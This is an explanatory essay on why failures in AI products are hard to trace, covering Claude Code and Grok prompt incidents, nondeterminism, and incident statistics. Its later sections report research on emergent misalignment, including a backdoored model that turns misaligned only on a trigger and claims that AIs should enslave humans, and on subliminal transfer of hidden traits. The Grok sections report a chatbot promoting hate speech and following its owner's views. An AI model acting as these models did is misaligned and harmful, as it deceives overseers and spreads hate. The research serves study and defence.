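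To users, this mistake in the code looked like a less capable model. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. The company described old sessions as a corner case, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in recent ones. He had 11 of them open when he wrote about the postmortem.

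Anthropic set the length limits by adding an instruction to the prompt, because Claude Opus 4.7, a new model, tended to write at length. The instruction limited text between tool calls (the model's requests to run a command or open a file) to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic released the instruction with the model on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop with both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

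### Why the evaluations missed the drop

An evaluation can reveal a problem only if its tasks trigger the problem. Anthropic hasn't named the evaluations that the length limits passed, but in an article about testing AI agents it says Claude Code's evaluations first covered narrow areas such as concision and file edits, and only later more complex behaviour. A test of concision would, if anything, reward a limit on length. The postmortem also attributes the harm to the length limits combined with other prompt changes, so a test of the limits without those changes could have missed it.

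Random variation can also hide a small drop. Suppose that a model passes 70 per cent of the 500 tasks in an evaluation. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves such a score, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 2.0 percentage points

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores of this kind is about 2.9 points, so a real drop of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Engineers would need about 1,900 tasks for the drop to be twice the standard error. They would need fewer if they tested both prompts on the same tasks, because hard tasks are hard for both.

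The variation is considerable in practice too. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at a set of programming tasks and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. Some of the variation remained even when they set the models' randomness setting to zero. The computers that run an evaluation also affect its results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that one model's score on a coding evaluation rose by 6 points when engineers removed the limits on memory and processing power. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences of less than 3 points on public leaderboards unless the test conditions match.

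The 3 per cent drop deserves some of the same scepticism. Anthropic gave no margin of error or number of runs, and didn't specify whether it meant percentage points. Running more evaluations also produces more false alarms. If 20 independent evaluations each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64 per cent. The drop appeared with two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and Anthropic lost little by removing the instruction. But the evidence is still much weaker than CrowdStrike's crash dump.

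### Why three changes looked like one decline

The lower effort setting and the deletion bug overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and the length limits came after Anthropic had fixed both. Each change affected different users. Someone who had set the effort level by hand wouldn't have noticed the new default, and someone who never returned to an old session wouldn't have encountered the bug. Taken together, the complaints showed no consistent pattern in how the product had become worse. Anthropic had started investigating them in early March, but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

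Bisection also fails here, because Claude Code got worse, then better, then worse again, and by different amounts for different people. Usage records could confirm that something had changed, but could not separate the causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an independent audit of 6,852 session files by Stella Laurenzo, who found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing first. Either lower effort or lost reasoning could plausibly have caused this shift.

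Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the prompt, to keep testing its lines by ablation, and to roll out more gradually any change that might reduce quality. Gradual rollout resembles the staged releases at Meta and CrowdStrike, but for a prompt it depends on finding a metric that falls when answers get worse. Crash counts and error rates would not have revealed any of the three problems with Claude Code.

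### Grok in May and July 2025

Prompt changes have also caused much more visible failures. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, runs the chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt and restored the previous version. It promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the change had bypassed the existing review process.

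Published prompts are of limited help to outsiders, because behaviour can change while the prompt stays the same. Earlier in 2025, xAI had removed an instruction that kept Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as sources of misinformation. In tests that April, Grok still didn't repeat its earlier criticism of them, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected that the company had also adjusted the model or its output.

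On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, begins with ordinary software. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code outside the model caused a set of old instructions to be added to Grok's prompt. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces the company's full thread, lists 11 instructions. xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and identified three of them as the main culprits:

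- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. The company deleted all the added instructions and replayed the posts that had set off the offensive replies, to confirm that the problem was gone. This is a proper counterfactual test of the whole set, but the evidence against the three individual lines is harder to judge because xAI didn't publish its ablation results. The 11 instructions form 55 possible pairs and 2,048 possible subsets, and testing each one would take many runs.

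The three lines that xAI named did not include the one that early news reports had blamed. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The instruction seemed a likely cause because it had appeared in Grok's prompt the weekend before and xAI removed it on 8 July. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, xAI brought back a prompt a week later that allowed such answers.

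The same article describes an experiment in which *New York Times* reporters put 41 political questions to Grok with system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By the 11 July version, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. On social topics such as abortion, its answers still leaned left. Someone reading the prompts could have guessed the general direction of the shift, but not which topics would be exceptions.

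### What a prompt line explains

A prompt line is a root cause in the strict sense if the failure disappears when engineers remove the line and returns when they put it back. In May, the line also explained much of what Grok said, because it concerned the subject that Grok kept raising. In July, the link was far less direct, because an instruction to reply like a human has no obvious connection with praising Hitler.

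CrowdStrike's explanation traced each step from the cause to the failure, so engineers could predict which other files would cause a crash. The list of three lines doesn't let them predict whether a reworded instruction would be safe, or whether the same lines would cause trouble with another model.

xAI and its owner also disagreed about how much the model itself had to do with the failure. The company's statement called the root cause independent of the underlying language model. But on 12 July, in a post that Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces, Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". These accounts can both be partly right. Faulty code added the lines, and the lines changed the replies, but the weights determined what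 form the change took. To find out how much depended on the weights, xAI could have given the same prompt and posts to a different model, but it reported no such test.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compared how system prompts affect the internal calculations of 17 language models other than Grok. Instructions about persona and format changed these calculations considerably, whereas safety instructions barely changed them. This may help explain why, by xAI's account, lines about style overrode Grok's values. But the finding concerns types of instruction, and doesn't explain why a particular sentence led to a particular reply.

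Sometimes no line in the prompt produced the behaviour. Grok 4, which xAI released the same week, often looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, although its system prompt contained no instruction to do so. xAI, quoted in Willison (2025), said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but identified xAI as its developer, and so searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), the updated prompt also contained a note that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works".

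## Why can a learned component's failure not be traced to a faulty line?

When neither the code nor the prompt explains a failure, investigators have to look at the weights. The learned mail filter that blocked a genuine invoice from a new supplier has only five numbers, and anyone can read them, but none is a mistake in the way that a mistyped "or" or a missing table row is. Engineers can still follow the usual steps of an investigation and get results, but those results don't identify anything to repair.

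### Nobody specified the parts

A programmer who suspects a fault in part of a written program can compare what that part does with what it should do. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School report, describe two ways to specify what a program should do. Engineers can state which output belongs to each input, or they can state the rules and methods the program must use. In machine learning, developers specify the intended behaviour only indirectly, by choosing a data set and a training objective.

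Kroll and Berzins describe the specification of a rule engine as implicit too, because its behaviour follows from the facts and rules it combines. But rule engines are much easier to debug than learned components. Algorithmic debugging of the declarative mail filter led to the missing row because someone in accounts could judge every intermediate result. The learned filter's intermediate results are contributions to a sum, such as 1.2 for the word "invoice", and nobody knows whether that number should have been 0.9.

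The labelled mails do specify the filter as a whole, in a loose sense. The National Academies committee considers data an incomplete specification of a learned component, since nobody can collect an example of every possible input. For inputs the examples don't cover, engineers have to assume that similar inputs should produce similar outputs. The committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. A correct label identifies the animal in a photograph but not which part of the photograph justifies the label.

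Engineers can write partial specifications. The textbook chapter *Safety* describes a robustness check, which requires that inputs close to each other receive the same output:

if d(*x*, *x*′) < ε, then f(*x*) = f(*x*′)

Here f is the model, d measures the distance between two inputs, and ε sets how close they have to be. This check can flag an unstable decision, but it can't tell whether a decision is right. The blocked invoice passes the check because the filter would still block it if any one of its features were missing.

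### The blocked invoice has no single cause

A counterfactual test on the invoice removes one feature at a time and adds up the remaining weights.

| Feature removed | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | Blocked |
| The word "invoice" | 0.5 | Blocked |
| Unfamiliar sender | 0.2 | Blocked |
| Attachment | 0.7 | Blocked |
| Sent at night | 0.9 | Blocked |

No single feature is a root cause by the strict definition, because the filter would still have blocked the invoice without it. Removing any two features lets the invoice through, with sums between −0.1 and −1.0. By contrast, removing any one of the four root causes of the Cloudflare outage would have prevented it.

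Delta debugging returns an answer here, but the answer depends on the order of the search. With the features in the order of the table, neither half of the list is enough to block the mail, and neither is any single feature. The algorithm then leaves out the word "invoice". The filter still blocks the mail, so the algorithm discards the word as irrelevant. It returns the other three features. If "sent at night" had come first, the algorithm would have discarded that instead. There are four such answers, each 1-minimal and each missing a different feature.

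An engineer could also edit the weights by hand. Lowering the base score from −2.8 to −4.6 releases the invoice, but no mail can then reach a sum above −0.1, so the filter never blocks anything. Changing the weight for an unfamiliar sender from 1.5 to −0.3 also releases the invoice, but the filter would then let unfamiliar senders through and still block the same mail from an established supplier, because its sum would be 0.2.

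A fraudulent email with the same four features as the invoice would get the same sum, so no choice of weights can separate the two. The best explanation may therefore be that the people who chose the features didn't include whether the company has just signed a contract with the sender. Investigators can't easily reach a conclusion like this about a large network, because it forms its own intermediate features and has far too many intermediate numbers for anyone to test every combination.

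### Where a weight comes from

An investigator might ask instead why the word "invoice" has a weight of 1.2. For this kind of filter, the training procedure gives an exact answer. Let *y* be 1 for a fraudulent mail and 0 for a genuine one, let *p* be the probability of fraud that the filter gives at that moment, and let *x* be 1 if the mail contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The slope of the loss is then (*p* − *y*)*x*. Each update subtracts the step size η times that slope, so the final weight is

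*w* = *w*₀ + η Σ (*y* − *p*)*x*

where *w*₀ is the starting value and the sum covers every mail that the algorithm processed, including repeats. With a step size of 0.01, a fraudulent mail that contains the word and gets a probability of 0.3 raises the weight by 0.007. A genuine one with the same probability lowers it by 0.003.

No single update can move the weight by more than 0.01. Raising it from 0 to 1.2 therefore takes at least 120 upward updates, and probably far more, because genuine mails that contain the word lower it. Mails without the word don't change this weight directly, but they change the other weights, which affect *p* for the mails that do contain it.

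If training continues until the updates cancel out, the filter's fraud probabilities for all the training mails containing "invoice" add up to the number of those mails labelled as fraud. If 300 mails contain the word and 120 of them are labelled as fraud, the 300 probabilities add up to 120. Ten mails mislabelled by an employee would change the weight for "invoice", but every correctly labelled mail also helps determine it, so a full explanation of the weight has to include the entire data set.

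Bisection also gives little indication of why the behaviour changed, although it can show when. Developers often save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and an engineer could search them for the point at which the invoice's sum rose above 0. But the mail processed at that point raised the sum above 0 only because many earlier messages had brought it close. Two neighbouring checkpoints also usually differ in almost every weight, whereas two neighbouring versions of a program may differ by one readable line.

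### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, argued that developers need machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour in software logic without outside data. A learned model mixes its inputs together, which the paper calls entanglement and summarises as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one feature change, the weights of all the others may change the next time the model is trained. Adding or removing a feature, choosing different training data or adjusting a learning setting can have the same effect.

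Suppose the company decides that penalising mails sent at night is unfair to suppliers in other time zones, and retrains the filter without that feature. If many of the night-time frauds also came from unfamiliar senders, the weight for unfamiliar senders will probably rise to make up for the missing feature. The new sum for the invoice could be higher or lower than the 0.9 in the table. It can't be predicted by subtraction alone, because subtracting a feature's weight only shows the effect of removing the feature from one mail, not from training.

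Entanglement also makes it harder to tell a cause from a coincidence. When two features usually occur together but only one affects the outcome, many learning methods credit both equally, or credit the wrong one. The model works until the features stop occurring together. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a shop that changes its product numbers and keeps both old and new numbers as features. The model still relies on the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills them in, and the model's predictions get worse.

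Correcting a feature that has always been slightly wrong can make a model's outputs worse, because training has adjusted the weights to the error. Written programs can also depend on each other's quirks, as DDD did on GDB's old wording, but there an engineer could find and change the code responsible, whereas a model's adjustment to an old error is spread across its weights. In products that combine several models, improving one model can also make the combination less accurate, if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the other models.

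### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Entanglement concerns changes that engineers make on purpose. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed that a model's behaviour can also depend on choices that nobody considers important, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on the standard test. The procedure returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily.

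In their main image experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, on the same photographs with the same settings. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices during training, such as the starting weights. The researchers tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, on distorted ones, and on ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

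| Test | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between copies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |

The copies had nearly the same scores on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted how well it would handle distorted ones. Despite their similar average scores, two copies disagreed, on average, on 16 per cent of the ordinary photographs and about half of those in ObjectNet.

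A larger model, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, was more accurate, but its accuracy still varied, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on those with altered contrast. The researchers also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

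D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from faults in the data. As an example of a data fault, they mention a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious ones. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so any retrained copy that did well on those images would tend to use them. If every retrained copy fails in the same way, investigators should suspect the data or the design. If only some copies fail, the failure also depends on chance, and investigators may find nothing in the data that separates a good copy from a bad one.

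### A counterfactual test means training again

Suppose an investigator suspects that 200 mails, which a temporary worker labelled carelessly, caused the failure. Training has mixed their effect into the weights, so a proper test means removing those mails, training a new filter from scratch and running it on the invoice. This takes seconds for the mail filter, and the result is repeatable, because a logistic regression usually has a single best set of weights that training reaches from any starting point.

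For a large language model, each test repeats an entire stage of training, and perhaps all of them. Testing suspected causes one at a time can also miss the real cause, as it did with the invoice's four features. If several groups of training examples each led to the same behaviour, the behaviour will persist when the investigator removes any one group. Each combination of groups the investigator wants to test needs its own training run.

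Random seeds add to the cost, because a network trained without the suspect data would differ from the original anyway. The investigator needs several runs with the data and several without. If the standard deviation between runs is *s* and there are *n* runs on each side, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

*s* × √(2/*n*)

For ResNet-50's accuracy on pixelated photographs, *s* is 2.4 points. If the suspect data lowered that accuracy by 1 point, an investigator would need about 46 training runs with the data and 46 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. On ordinary photographs, where *s* is about 0.1 points, one run of each kind would be enough. Failures in unusual situations therefore take the most runs to explain, and they are often the ones that lead to incidents.

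Using the same seed for both runs doesn't solve the problem. Removing examples normally changes which of the remaining ones the algorithm processes together and in what order, so the two runs still diverge. Even if engineers prevented this, the result would hold only for that seed. They can instead estimate the influence of training examples without retraining, but they then have to check how closely the estimates match the results retraining would give.

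### Why a replay can give a different answer

Investigators can at least try to reproduce the failure. With a language model, they can set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to zero. The model then always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, describes a test of whether Qwen3-235B, a large open model, gives the same answer each time it receives the same request. The researchers sent it "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts. The most common appeared 78 times, so a single replay under the same conditions would have had less than an 8 per cent chance of exactly matching whichever text a user had received.

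All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The model chooses each token based on the text before it, so once one token differs, the rest can differ too.

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because adding 0.1 doesn't change the stored value of 10²⁰, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In a language model such errors are usually tiny, but they can decide which token ranks first when two are almost equally probable.

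Thinking Machines found that differences between repeated runs of a language model do not come from the order in which a graphics processor's cores finish. Many engineers had blamed this order because the processor runs calculations on many cores at once and might add up the results as each core finishes. But the operations that a language model normally uses to produce text don't depend on which core finishes first. When the researchers repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last bit.

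The actual cause was that other users' requests can affect the rounding in someone's answer. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes because this is faster, and the order affects the rounding.

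The researchers wrote kernels that keep the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 texts produced with them were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first version of the new kernels took 55, and an improved version took 42. They had put little effort into making the kernels faster.

The variation came from kernels that people had written, so the researchers could investigate it in the ordinary way. They found the cause, changed it and saw the variation disappear. But an investigator who replays a conversation from a commercial service usually controls neither the kernels nor the batch size, and different hardware or software versions can also change the rounding. The practical alternative is to send the request many times and count the failures. Some failures will reappear in nearly every run, but if one doesn't, the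 investigator can't conclude that the original report was mistaken.

Training is even harder to replay exactly. Thinking Machines notes that one operation commonly used in training language models is slow unless the processor cores add their results in whatever order they finish. Two training runs can therefore produce different weights even with the same data, settings and seed.

### Emergent misalignment

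Since retraining is so expensive, investigators may prefer to search the training data for examples that resemble the failure. They would have found none in an experiment first reported in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and much of the work that followed.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for code and the reply was code with a security vulnerability, without any comment or explanation. After training, the model wrote insecure code in more than 80 per cent of new tasks, as the researchers expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and dangerous or illegal advice. On a set of selected questions,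 20 per cent of its answers were "misaligned" in this sense, compared with none from the original model. The figure for GPT-4.1, a later model, was about 50 per cent.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user's request explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for instance for educational purposes. The insecure code was identical with and without such a request, so its content can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent that the examples imply, which is helpful when the user wants to study insecure code but harmful when the user doesn't expect it and gets no warning.

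An ordinary check of the trained model could miss the problem too. *Emergent Misalignment*, the original 2025 paper, describes a version of the experiment in which the training examples contained insecure code only when the request contained a certain trigger. The resulting model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. An investigator who didn't know the trigger would have seen a model that behaved normally.

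The researchers also looked for when the effect appeared. They trained several copies of an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on secure or insecure code and tested the checkpoints every 10 training steps. The probabilities the two groups assigned to misaligned answers began to diverge after about 40 steps, and the gap then widened steadily. The groups had started to differ earlier in their ability to write insecure code, and that ability continued to improve. The checkpoints contained no single change that an engineer could reverse, and stopping training early would not have cleanly separated the coding skill from the misalignment.

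Other groups have since found the effect after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports, with up to 40 per cent of answers misaligned. They have also found it in open models from several developers. The effect is nearly absent in weaker models and stronger when a question resembles the training examples in format. In one group's experiments, it appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the code examples were insecure. Most of the training sets were at least partly synthetic. When researchers used incorrect answers written by people, the models also became misaligned, but they tended to become incoherent as well. Another language model scored misalignment in the main experiments, and Betley and colleagues caution that the scores may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

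Researchers still disagree about the explanation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to narrow fine-tuning eroding a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the full explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had been pretrained but not safety-trained. They advise caution about the exact rates in that test, because the base model answered everything with code, which made it hard to distinguish insecure code from misaligned answers. The erosion account could still be right for some models.

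An investigator could have found every vulnerability in the 6,000 examples and still had no reason to expect the model to praise the Nazis. Developers often fine-tune models on narrow tasks, as this experiment did.

### Subliminal learning

The insecure code was visibly bad, but in subliminal learning a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and two studies from 2026 repeat their experiment and examine why it works.

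The experiment uses two copies of the same model, called the teacher and the student. Researchers give the teacher a system prompt such as "You love cats" and ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune the student on the remaining sequences, without the cat prompt, and ask it questions such as what its favourite animal is. The student often answers that it likes cats, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

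In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace most of the effect to a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in a particular way when added to its intermediate results. The prompt about cats has roughly the same effect on the teacher as adding such a vector. The vector makes the teacher more likely to mention cats and, as a side effect, slightly changes which digits it picks. The student starts with the same weights, so it can match those digits better by shifting its own intermediate results in the same direction, which also gives it the preference for cats.

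The researchers tested this explanation in both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was generating numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. When they undid the shift in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared. The explanation also accounts for why preferences for some animals, such as raccoons and giraffes, didn't transfer. The vectors for those animals didn't change the model's answers in the first place. It also explains why traits rarely pass between different models, since a vector that represents cats in one model has different side effects in another.

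Subliminal learning is fragile, however. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on a cheap form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method leaves the original table of weights *W*₀ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables, *B* and *A*:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

The number α scales the addition, and the rank *r* determines the number of new weights. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training about 65,000 weights instead of nearly 17 million. Without training, 9 per cent of answers mentioned wolves. When the researchers tried to pass on a preference for wolves, the share was 1 per cent at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512. The preference was not passed on when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues also found such an effect only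 with low-rank training.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers had the same default prompt during training and testing. When the researchers removed that prompt for the test, the share fell to 13 per cent. When they trained and tested with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, the share rose as high as 98 per cent.

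These limits make it less likely that subliminal learning explains a given incident, but they don't rule it out. Low-rank training is common, and developers often train models on the outputs of other models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI hasn't published how that service trains models, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply there.

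Nief and colleagues report that the random seed used to generate the numbers mattered much more than the seed used in training, so two data sets from the same teacher, with the same prompt and the same kind of random-looking numbers, can by chance differ greatly in how much of the trait they pass on. Other researchers have traced the signal to particular positions in the data, where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different digits. An investigator has to run the models and compare their predictions to find those positions, because a person can't recognise them by reading the numbers.

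### Substitutes for each debugging step

Engineers have a substitute for each step of an ordinary investigation, but each substitute leaves a question open.

| Step for a written program | Nearest substitute for a learned component | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each part with its specification | Test the whole component on labelled examples and unusual inputs | Which internal numbers are wrong |
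| Reproduce the failure | Repeat the request many times and count the failures, or use kernels that ignore batch size | Whether the original conditions were the same |
| Bisect the version history | Test saved checkpoints | Why the behaviour changed at that point |
| Reduce the input by delta debugging | Remove features or parts of the input, alone and in combination | Which of several sufficient combinations matters |
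| Read the faulty line | Read the training data | Effects that a reader would not expect from the data |
| Change one cause and run the program again | Retrain without the suspect data, using several seeds, or estimate its influence | Small effects and overlapping causes |
| Correct the line | Retrain the component, or add written rules around it | Side effects on other behaviour, or failures that the rules don't cover |
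| Add a regression test | Add the failure to an evaluation and set an acceptable failure rate | Similar inputs that the evaluation doesn't contain |

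## What have published investigations of AI products found?

Studies of outages in machine learning systems trace most of them to ordinary software, hardware and configuration. This is some evidence that trained weights rarely cause failures, in which case the difficulty of investigating them would matter little. But the studies mostly cover failures that monitoring software can detect, such as a server that returns errors. Much of the evidence about services that run normally but give bad answers comes from a few detailed accounts that companies have published about their own products.

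### How often the learned component is at fault

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examines outages from almost 15 years of running one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines, a chain of programs that collects data, trains models on it and puts the models into service. The paper classifies the outages by whether they were specific to machine learning and by whether they arose because the pipeline ran across many machines. Most were not specific to machine learning.

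McGlohon, a colleague at Google, later reported in the talk *Demystifying ML in Production* that 30 per cent of the outages were "inherent to ML" and 40 per cent "inherent to distributed systems". The original study used two separate classifications, so an outage could presumably count under both or neither.

*Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), a set of Stanford course notes, puts the sample at only 96 outages, 60 of which had causes not directly related to machine learning. The other 36 make up 37.5 per cent, more than McGlohon's 30 per cent, perhaps because the two accounts treat borderline cases differently. In a sample this small, a share of 30 per cent has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so neither figure is precise. Both also describe a single pipeline at a single company, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

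The ordinary causes included errors in how a program scheduled the work, and programs that joined data from several sources incorrectly. Faults like these can look like problems with the model. Underwood (2021) notes in *SRE for ML* that once a model is stable, a drop in its quality often comes from a stalled pipeline, a lack of resources or a wrong setting on the servers. According to the Stanford notes, much of what looks on a dashboard like a change in the outside world is an internal error, such as missing values that a program filled in wrongly. Investigators therefore have good reason to rule out ordinary faults first, especially as these usually take less work to test for.

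Microsoft researchers published newer figures in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, which sorts severe incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 by root cause.

| Root cause | Share of incidents (%) |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as worn-out hardware | 27.2 |
| Configuration | 24.5 |
| Bugs in code | 21.5 |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1 |
| Mistakes by operators | 12.7 |

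The shares add up to 100 per cent, and none of the categories covers a model's weights or training. In 14.5 per cent of the incidents, the main symptom was an invalid output, meaning poor or inappropriate content or a malfunctioning content filter. Some of these had ordinary causes. A faulty graphics processor, for example, can make a model produce gibberish. The classification can't show how many of the others came from training.

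A bigger problem is that the researchers included only incidents with a detailed root cause analysis, which excluded any that engineers could not explain. If failures that come from training are harder to explain, this rule excludes a larger share of them than of any other kind.

The same study compares AI services with Microsoft's other cloud services, using a broader set of incidents.

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
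|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, rather than monitoring software | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitoring software reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in Microsoft's own units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Microsoft did not release the real durations. By these averages, engineers took about 1.7 times as long to bring an AI incident under control, although the study gives 1.83 in another passage. The AI services were younger, with nearly 46 per cent still in development or preview, which probably explains part of the difference. The researchers also blame the difficulty of diagnosis, because an unexpected output might come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's mistake.

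*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 in Microsoft's system for running large language models. About 60 per cent were failures of the inference engine, the program that loads a model's weights and runs it, and another 20 per cent were infrastructure failures. Monitoring software detected about 74 per cent of the incidents. A later analysis of the same incidents by Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that engineers still handled most of them by hand and needed up to 49 hours.

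In nearly all of these incidents, a server reported an error. The five most common error codes account for 155 of the 156 incidents, and a general "internal server error" accounts for 115. Badly wrong answers normally reach the user with a success code, so a study of this kind would contain few of them.

The Stanford notes explain the difference with a translation service. The failure is obvious if the service returns nothing, but a user who gets a wrong translation may not know enough French to notice, and a single mistake is within the normal error rate. *ML Outage Fable* (Underwood, 2021) adds that many incidents are first noticed in public because the quality of a model is hard to monitor. *Incident Response*, a chapter from an O'Reilly book that Underwood co-wrote, warns that resolving an incident in a machine learning system can be very different from resolving one elsewhere. The warning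 deserves some weight because Underwood's own study found that most outages had ordinary causes.

### Three bugs behind Claude's worse answers

A learned component can make even an ordinary software bug harder to find. In early August 2025, some users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, traces the complaints to three bugs in the software and servers that run the models, none of which involved the weights.

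| Bug | Began | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers | Corrected from 4 September |
| Wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Code change exposed a compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The most probable token sometimes went missing | Rolled back from 4 September |

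The first bug affected Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic was preparing servers for a new version with a much larger context window, the amount of text that a model can process at once. Some ordinary requests went to those servers by mistake. The answers were worse there, and Anthropic does not explain why.

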